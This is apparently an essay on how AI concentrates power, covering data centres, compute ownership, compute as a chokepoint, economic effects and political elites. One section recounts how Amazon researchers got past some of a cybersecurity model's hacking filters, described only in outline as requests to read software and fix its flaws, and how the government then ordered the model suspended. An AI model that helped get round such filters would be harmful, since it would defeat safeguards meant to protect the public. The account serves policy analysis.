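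| Few permanent jobs | Very little, because the machines need few staff | Machinery |
| Higher electricity bills | Could bring its own power or use less at peak times | Siting and pricing rules |
| Strain on local water | Could change the cooling system | Siting and pricing rules |
| Lost tax revenue | Could refuse exemptions, though public property often pays no tax at all | Siting and pricing rules |
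| Turbines without permits or controls | Could wait for a permit and install controls first | Owner's conduct |

The harms that come from the machinery overlap with those that come from the rules. Noise comes from the machinery, but a council can prevent most of the annoyance by keeping data centres half a mile from houses. Bills depend mainly on the rules, but an owner could help by slowing its computers when electricity prices are extreme. In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, when the grid could add both power stations and lines, extreme prices appeared in only one to three periods of three hours each summer. They did not test how much households would save if data centres paused at those times.

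Of the harms that data centres do, air pollution depends most clearly on the owner. xAI's turbines would pollute whoever ran them, but the company chose to start them before it had permits or pollution controls. A public owner might not have behaved better. In 2008 the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned company that generates most of Memphis's electricity, was responsible for one of the country's worst coal ash spills.

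xAI's conduct also depended on officials who let it continue. The health department could have demanded permits in 2024, when the groups wrote to it. It accepted the exemption instead, and the turbines stayed on.

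## Who controls the computers that AI runs on

The company that owns a data centre is often not the one using it. By May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic decides what the chips in Colossus 1 do, although xAI still owns the data centre. These rental figures come from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips, spending and models.

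A company that owns chips can choose who rents them and set the price. The renter can use the chips until the contract ends and usually decides what runs on them, though there are exceptions. For example, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that Anthropic may be unable to switch the chips used for those customers to research.

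Many more parties can cut off a data centre than can run one, and they don't need to know how to train a model to do it. The owner can refuse to renew the tenant's contract, the utility can disconnect the power, and Nvidia can sell its next chips to someone else. A government may be able to forbid all of them to deal with the tenant.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

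The companies that use AI chips are a different group from those that own them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates for five American frontier developers. The table compares these with the owners' holdings, which come mainly from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). All figures are in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

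| Company | Compute it owned | Compute its frontier developer used (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | No estimate |
| Amazon | 2.5 | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.25 | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) |
| Oracle | 1.0 | No estimate |
| xAI | About 0.55 | 0.6 (0.55–0.7) |
| OpenAI | Very little | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) |
| Anthropic | Very little | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) |

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other developer while owning hardly any of it. Google owned about three times as much compute as its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used. The rest served Google's cloud customers and its own products, such as search and advertising.

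Epoch AI estimates ownership indirectly because chip makers rarely name their customers. It first works out total chip sales from the makers' revenue and average prices. Nvidia discloses roughly what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch divides that share among the five hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's reported spending. It credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves. Epoch then runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, and reports the middle result with a range that covers 90% of the results.

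The best evidence of how much computing power an AI company uses is its electricity capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated that this was enough for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at about 1.1 kilowatts each, assuming that OpenAI had the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave almost the same answer. The figure for Anthropic is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on computing that year. The estimates for Google and Meta are weaker still, since outsiders have to guess how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and everything else.

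The two columns also measure slightly different things. The ownership figures count chips when the maker records the sale, but installing them can take months. Makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch thinks only 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers used 6.1 million in total, which is about 38% of the world's working AI compute on the higher estimate and half on the lower. The figure for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips. An H100-equivalent is a rough unit because it compares chips by their top arithmetic speed and ignores differences in memory and software.

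The use of AI compute may soon become more concentrated. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years. In a simple case from Epoch's newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

Few companies can afford to own computers on this scale. The hyperscalers spent $156 billion on capital investments in the first three months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. Capital investment now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, so they may not be able to keep increasing it at this pace unless AI earns them much more.

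### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the squares, so large companies count for much more than small ones. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), while a market of a hundred companies with equal shares scores 100.

Out of a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, Google's share is 25%, Microsoft's 17.5%, Amazon's 12.5%, Meta's 11.25% and Oracle's 5%. The sum is:

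25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240

Other owners hold the remaining 28.75%. They add almost nothing to the index if they are all tiny, and at most about 140 points if none is larger than Oracle. The index for ownership is therefore between 1,240 and 1,380, about the same as for a market of seven or eight equal companies. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so ownership of AI compute is well below that threshold by this measure.

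The result depends heavily on what counts as the market. If it consists only of the five frontier developers, and their shares are the compute they use, the index is about 2,220. Any group of five scores at least 2,000, so that figure is mostly a result of leaving everyone else out. The worldwide figure of 1,240 includes too much. It counts Meta's chips, though Meta has no cloud business from which a start-up could rent computing, and chips that Google needs for its own search engine. A start-up's choice of suppliers is therefore narrower than the worldwide figure implies, but nobody has published the data needed to work out by how much.

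The index also treats the owners as independent rivals, which they are not. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main providers of computing capacity. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents chips to it. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic.

The index also leaves out anyone who has power over all the owners at once. Nearly all the owners buy from Nvidia, and Nvidia and Google both rely on TSMC to make their most advanced chips. All five hyperscalers are American companies, so a single government can give orders to the owners of 71% of the world's AI compute.

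### Compute as a chokepoint

Governments trying to control AI could target its data, algorithms, researchers or computers. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons for thinking that computers are the easiest of these to control. Most later versions of the chokepoint argument start from their paper.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a city and shows up in satellite images and planning applications, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Compute is also excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it, because a chip can't be copied the way published code can. It is quantifiable, so regulators can set thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company with 10,000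 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that threshold in 29 days. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore tell roughly what it could train, and how soon. Finally, the chips come from few suppliers. Besides Nvidia and TSMC, they depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

These four properties could let a government find out who has compute, influence who gets it and stop those who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues warned that the same controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

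Epoch's estimates show that outsiders can still detect and count most of the world's AI compute, though they cannot tell who owns the last quarter or so. Restricting who gets chips has proved harder. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers moved more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, and Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad. These chips fall far short of the millions that Chinese companies would need to catch up with the American hyperscalers, so the export controls may still have a large effect even though some chips get through.

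Chip supply has become more varied since 2024. Google now gets about four-fifths of its compute from chips it designed itself. In China, Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of computing power, at least nominally, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's sales. Such controls give rival countries a reason to develop alternatives. Chip manufacturing has changed much less than chip design, and Google still depends on TSMC to make its chips.

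Counting the operations in a training run is also less informative than it used to be. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and about half to answer users. In 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A regulator who watched only for very large training runs would miss most of what OpenAI's computers do.

### Running AI without a large data centre

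The chokepoint matters less if people can run good AI on machines that nobody else controls. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his own site in November 2026 about running Qwen 3.8, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop (Willison 2026). Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, the model takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop.

Such a model is slow but usable. To produce each token, the laptop has to read all the parameters from memory. A laptop that reads 400 gigabytes a second can do this about 30 times a second, so a reply that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes between five and six minutes. Because the model runs on the laptop, nobody can cut off its user by cancelling a contract or writing to a cloud company.

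The most capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first half of 2026, by Epoch's measure. But the best of them are far too big for a laptop. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, so it has to run on a server with several specialised chips. A university or a medium-sized company could own such a server and stop relying on the hyperscalers, though it would still rely on Nvidia for the chips.

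Training a model still takes thousands of chips working together, so people who download models depend on a developer with a large data centre continuing to give them away. If the developer stops, they keep the models they already have but fall behind as newer ones come out.

Efficiency has not reduced the demand for large data centres so far, although Schneier and Sanders expect that it may. Epoch's researchers estimate that the number of tokens people want is growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Cheaper AI may lead people to use more of it, especially for agents that work for hours on a single task. Personal devices therefore do much more to weaken the hyperscalers' control over abilities that are a year or two old than their control over the newest models.

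### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending their own systems.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this on Thursday, June 11, according to press reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Sy and Hudgins, reporting for PBS, wrote that he warned them on the Friday. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the White House had asked for its opinion. The company said only that governments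 often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Other officials said they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security.

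At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Commerce used its power to require a licence for a particular export by sending a company a private letter, which takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It had never used one so broadly, and according to Nolan the government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public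 was already using.

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers, while the model's parameters stay on servers that Anthropic rents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that the rule Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law already covered it. By contrast, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the government's legal framework at least "facially plausible", but says that Congress should set proper standards. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on June 23.

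Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the bypass involved asking the model to read software and fix its flaws, which had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

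Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the bypass sound trivial, but Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal told PBS that many cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers a single working demonstration of an attack, and Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including one of its own small ones, could produce it too. Officials may have known something else. They suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, according to Semafor, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had.

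Access came back in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised to give officials more access to its most advanced models before release, along with staff time and computing power for their tests. An administration official had told Axios during the dispute that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government first.

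### Control without ownership

The US government drew its power from its authority over an American company. It did not own the chips, the data centres or the models. It did not order Amazon or Google to switch anything off, and the computers went on running Anthropic's other models. The result would have been the same if Anthropic had owned every chip it used.

Anthropic could carry out the order in one evening, withdrawing Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of people, because every copy ran on machines under contract to the company or its cloud partners. If Anthropic had published the model's parameters, users could have kept running their own copies, and the government would have had to pursue them one by one.

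Amazon exerted influence quietly, by giving the government information, and it had the expertise and standing to be believed. It rented computing power to Anthropic and could have pressured the company by threatening to withhold chips, but nothing suggests that it did. There is also no sign that Amazon meant to hurt Anthropic. It had a large investment in the company and sold Fable 5 to its own cloud customers, so the shutdown cost Amazon money too.

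How reassuring this is depends on whether people worry more about the power of AI companies or that of the government. Those who fear that these companies have escaped all control can point out that officials made one of the most valuable of them withdraw its best product within hours. But officials did this through a private letter that named no specific threat, and the company was already suing the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied that the letter was connected to the dispute. Voters and customers had no way to check, because Commerce did not have to give its reasons in public or persuade a judge beforehand. Officials could use the same power to protect the public from a dangerous model or to punish a company that had displeased the president.

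The government's control was also limited. It lasted 18 days, covered only two models, and depended on Anthropic choosing to comply rather than fight. Rozenshtein thought the administration had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

People in other countries had no say. The British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 when access was cut off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, warned that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug that country. In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Christakis disagrees with those who saw the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and thinks it may have reflected a real security concern. He is probably right about the motive, since the order cut off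 Americans too. But the users who lost access were just as dependent even if the order wasn't aimed at them. A European government that owned a large data centre would have been in the same position unless it also had its own model to run there.

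## Economic power from AI

Anthropic had to obey the government over Fable 5, but its owners may still become enormously rich from AI. Economic power is the ability to set terms for others through ownership, wealth or a strong market position. High profits, dominant companies, billionaires' fortunes and a fall in workers' share of income can each occur without the others, but people who fear that AI will concentrate economic power often cite them as if they were the same thing.

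Market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing many customers, is different from profit. A firm that makes cooling equipment can earn record profits during a building boom even if it has a dozen rivals. An AI developer may have market power because its customers have built their software around its model, and still lose money because it spends so much on training the next one.

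Companies can also exercise market power more through rules than through prices. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls it "private governance" when a company's terms of service work like public regulations. He thinks the danger is greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal.

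The wealth a person holds in shares depends on what investors will pay for them, which can be a great deal even before the company makes a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations. But Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, doubt that either company can stay profitable.

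The labour share is the percentage of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. If ten thousand small firms each replaced one employee with software, the labour share would fall, but none of the owners would become powerful. If every household owned the same amount of stock, the fall would not widen the gap between rich and poor either.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting AI to concentrate economic power has four premises:

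1. AI replaces a large amount of paid work.
2. The income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, meaning companies, machines and other productive property.
3. A small number of people own most of that capital.
4. Wealth on that scale escapes the ordinary checks on power.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a version of this argument. The full conclusion depends on all four premises. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

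### Has AI replaced paid work?

Young people in some office jobs already seem to have lost work to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The study accounted for changes at each company, so a general hiring freeze at technology firms cannot explain the result. The losses were mostly in work where AI does the task itself instead of helping a person do it.

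American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and blamed AI for 121,401 of them, according to a Taiwanese news report, 方 (2026), *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. That is about a fifth of the cuts, and more than twice the AI total for all of 2025. However, employers choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer hearing about AI to hearing about weak sales. In October, employers blamed AI for only 1,265 cuts, the fewest in any month of the year.

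National figures show little effect so far. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr also saw little evidence of economy-wide job losses in his July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

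Researchers disagree more about pay. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that companies had mainly cut jobs and left pay alone. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo found the opposite. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do to judge which were exposed to AI. After 2023, real wage growth in the exposed occupations fell by 6.7%, with no detectable effect on employment. It fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners had no measurable loss. Edlich and Slok put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The loss matters a great deal to those workers, but the total is only 0.2% of all American wages and salaries.

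Average wages can also mislead. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares 281 occupations that involve mostly mental work. In those that involve more carrying out of tasks, employment grew more slowly between 2019 and 2025, but average pay grew faster. One possible reason is that the lowest-paid workers left first. If three people earn $20, $30 and $40 an hour and the company dismisses the first, the average rises from $30 to $35 even though nobody got a raise.

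Total employment may not fall even when a machine takes over a task. One study in Marciniak's review of research on industrial robots found job and wage losses in the parts of the United States that used robots most. In Germany, robots displaced factory workers, but jobs in services made up for the losses, partly because fewer young people went into manufacturing. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment because manufacturers expanded.

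AI could help less skilled workers in particular. Barr cites an experiment in which professionals wrote short reports and analyses with and without AI. With AI, they took 40% less time and the quality rose by 18%, with the weakest writers improving most. But the experiment did not test whether employers would keep as many writers. At that speed, a company could produce the same number of reports in 60% of the hours, so it would have to sell about two-thirds more reports to keep everyone employed for the same hours.

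There is good evidence that AI has hurt some groups of workers, but not that it has replaced a large part of paid work. Most of the detailed data end in 2025, so they miss the effect of newer AI agents that can do a day's work on their own. Forecasts vary too widely to help much. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but the same chance of automating every occupation only by 2116.

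### Is workers' income moving to owners?

The American labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that it had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Corporate margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP, according to The News International's *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (2026).

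AI cannot have caused most of this fall. The labour share of business income was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Even if AI caused the whole drop from 54% to 52.8%, that would be little more than one of the thirteen points lost since 1960. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says the economy's surprising productivity gains so far also predate AI.

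The money that workers lose may also go to people who have nothing to do with AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share of income came from housing and from companies' mark-ups over cost. Some of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment, so it is neither wages nor profit. This expense could become large if companies have to replace AI chips every few years.

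*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites more direct evidence from a 2025 study, which found that AI development lowered the labour share across European regions.

Wages can rise even when the labour share falls. Suppose a company's output is worth $100 and it pays $53 of that to workers. If AI then raises output to $120 and pay to $60, the workers are $7 better off, but their share falls from 53% to 50% because $13 of the extra $20 goes elsewhere.

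*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) uses a model of the economy to work out when AI would lower wages or the labour share, which is the share of income that goes to workers. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies swap workers for AI when AI becomes cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% fall in that relative price leads companies to use over 1% more AI per worker, the elasticity is above 1 and the labour share falls. Wages fall only if the elasticity passes a second, higher threshold. At the model's starting values, a 10% expansion of AI raises real wages but lowers the labour share from 53% to 52.5%.

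*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It proves that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, and that more automation raises wages if the actual share is above that level. Neither model settles what AI will do, because nobody yet knows how easily companies across the economy can substitute it for people. But someone can accept that owners will get a larger share and still expect most workers to become richer.

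### If ten points of income moved to profits

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held 50.9% of the company stock and mutual funds that households own, while the poorest half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). These Federal Reserve figures include stock in private companies, as Duprey (2026) explains in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*.

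If AI moved ten points of national income from wages to profits, and those profits went to households in proportion to the stock they own now, the richest 1% would receive 5.1 points (10 × 0.509) and the poorest half would receive 0.06 (10 × 0.006). With a national income of $25 trillion, a little below the current American figure, ten points would be $2.5 trillion a year. The United States has about 134 million households, so those in the richest 1% would gain an average of $950,000 a year each. Those in the poorest half would gain an average of about $220, but would probably lose far more in wages.

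That is too high an estimate for the richest 1%, because it leaves out foreign investors and pensions. The 50.9% does not cover workplace retirement accounts, which are spread more evenly. The richest 1% hold about 12% of the money in them, adding 10.6% from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) to the 1.2% in a companion series for the top 0.1%. Suppose foreigners own 20% of the stock, these accounts own another 20% and households own the rest directly. The richest 1% then receive 3.3 points:

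10 × (0.6 × 0.509 + 0.2 × 0.118) ≈ 3.3

The richest 1% of households also earn wages. If they bore a tenth of the loss, their net gain would be 2.3 points, nearly a quarter of the money shifted. Taxes on profits would reduce that gain further.

In other ways, the estimate may be too low. It is based on the ownership of all companies, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* expects ownership of AI to be even more concentrated than ownership of capital in general. Founders, employees and early investors own much of the leading developers. But companies often keep their profits, so some of the gain would come as higher share prices, which can fall again.

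The premise that few people own most capital is therefore well supported, but AI did not create this concentration. The richest 1% held 42.7% of the stock owned by households in 1989, 39.3% in 2001 and 52.4% in 2019, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2024). Their share is now slightly below the 2019 peak, but rising stock prices have still made the very richest much wealthier. Since 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1% has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68% (Osmonbekov, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, 2026).

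### Does great wealth escape ordinary checks?

Competitors, courts, tax authorities and investors all limit what rich people can do. Employees do too, because they can refuse to cooperate, but 80,000 Hours argues that AI could remove this check. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atom bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone in charge of so many people has to persuade most of them that the work is acceptable. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The company could have ignored the letter if AI agents had been doing the work.

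Wealth held in shares is less secure than it looks. Schneier and Sanders point out that SpaceX's share price fell sharply within weeks of the company's first public sale of shares, and an owner who tries to sell a large stake quickly can push the price down further. But losing wealth does not always mean losing control. Mark Zuckerberg owns a small minority of Meta, but his shares carry extra voting rights that give him most of the votes, so he would still control the company even if its share price halved and he became much poorer.

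Ordinary checks still work against AI companies to some extent, as Anthropic's compliance with the Fable 5 order shows. No company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest as a description of the present, although it could become more plausible if companies needed far fewer employees. It also depends on how easily owners can turn money into political influence.

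### Governments that need their citizens less

Governments currently have a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, because such people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies provided most of a government's income, because the government could then close half its schools and lose little revenue.

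Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they could not run without human work and participation. If AI replaces people in all of them, each could stop serving people without anyone planning a coup. Losses in one area would also make the others harder to defend. People without wages have less money for political campaigns that might protect them, and because they also buy less, companies give less attention to what they want. Votes and laws would remain, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these would be enough to protect people once nobody depended on the voters.

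Supporters of this view often compare AI revenue to oil revenue. Some oil states earn so much from selling oil that they hardly need to tax their people, and can pay for public services and the police without asking for their consent. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns that concentrating wealth through automation might cause political problems like those of resource-rich countries.

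The evidence on oil is disputed. Oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, some from before they found oil. They found no general tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and began collecting most of the profits. If they are right, the danger depends on how much of the money reaches the government. Norway has collected huge sums from oil since the 1970s and remains a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

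AI companies also differ from oilfields in that they can threaten to move their investment abroad. A government that relies on AI revenue might therefore become more like Gary, the steel city whose officials depended on a company they did not control.

People can also have political influence without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work and receive large sums from the state, yet politicians court them because they vote. This is a good reason to doubt that citizens would lose all influence as soon as they stopped paying most of the taxes. But retired people live in countries where governments still depend on other people's work. Every democracy so far has needed most of its citizens as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

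Much would have to change before this danger arose. Individual income and payroll taxes, which people pay mostly on their wages, still provide roughly four-fifths of American federal revenue.

### Would competition spread the gains?

Barr considers two possible futures. In one, competition makes AI cheap and widely available, giving small businesses access to skills they could not afford before. In the other, a few developers dominate and most of the returns go to their owners. He said in a November speech that competition had so far kept access relatively broad, according to the news agency IANS in *US: Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026).

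Falling prices support the more hopeful view. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

Schneier and Sanders think competition may ruin the leading developers. They argue that the best models perform so similarly that customers can choose on price, and that business customers are learning to use fewer tokens. Developers also have little time to recover the cost of a model before a newer one replaces it. Free open-weight models add to the competition, as they are only about four months behind the best ones.

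If a developer spends $6 billion on a model and a free rival catches up after four months, the developer has to earn $1.5 billion a month above its running costs to break even in that time. If its lead lasted a year, $500 million a month would be enough.

Schneier and Sanders give no financial accounts to show that OpenAI or Anthropic will fail to do this. Customers do not always leave when a free model catches up, because moving their software and data costs money and many want the newest abilities. Free models also run on expensive chips, so companies that rent out computers can profit from them.

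There are also reasons to expect less competition in future. Barr cites the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who argue that AI favours large companies because data, computing power and better models reinforce one another. AI also speeds up research on the next model, so a company that gets ahead may stay ahead. If that advantage grows, open-weight developers may fall further behind.

Concentrated power remains a concern even if AI developers struggle to make a profit. A developer that loses money is using its investors' wealth to subsidise its customers, which spreads some of the gains for as long as the investors are willing to pay. But Google and Microsoft can fund AI with profits from their other businesses. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money, Google or Microsoft could buy its technology and hire its researchers, leaving fewer competitors.

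Cheap AI could also speed up the replacement of paid work. If a law firm uses a free model to do the work of ten paralegals, no AI company profits. The firm's partners keep the money they used to spend on the paralegals' wages, unless rival firms cut their fees, in which case clients benefit. Competition between AI developers therefore reduces the risk that a few of them collect all the gains, but it doesn't give the paralegals another job. As Barr says, competition alone would not reduce inequality.

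## Political power over AI and through AI

Owners of rich AI companies who want political power have to help candidates they favour win, persuade officials or take office themselves, because owning a company does not put them in charge of a government. A political elite is the small group of people whose offices, money or access let them shape decisions that bind everyone else. By this definition, it includes the president, the heads of the largest AI companies and a few very large campaign donors. The danger they pose to the public depends partly on whether they act together.

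### Mills's power elite and its critics

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the leaders of the biggest companies, the armed forces and the executive branch made the most important decisions in the United States. They came from similar schools and clubs, had interests in common and moved between one another's institutions. A retired general, for example, could join the board of a company that sold weapons to the military. Mills did not think these leaders met in secret to run the country. He thought Congress and most interest groups bargained over lesser matters, and that ordinary citizens had little say in either kind of decision.

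Pluralists replied that rival groups check one another. David Riesman, another sociologist, had described "veto groups" that were strong enough to block measures they disliked but too weak to govern. Robert Dahl argued in 1958 that to prove a ruling elite exists, researchers would have to identify a definite group, find a fair sample of decisions on which it disagreed with everyone else, and show that it regularly won, which Mills had not done.

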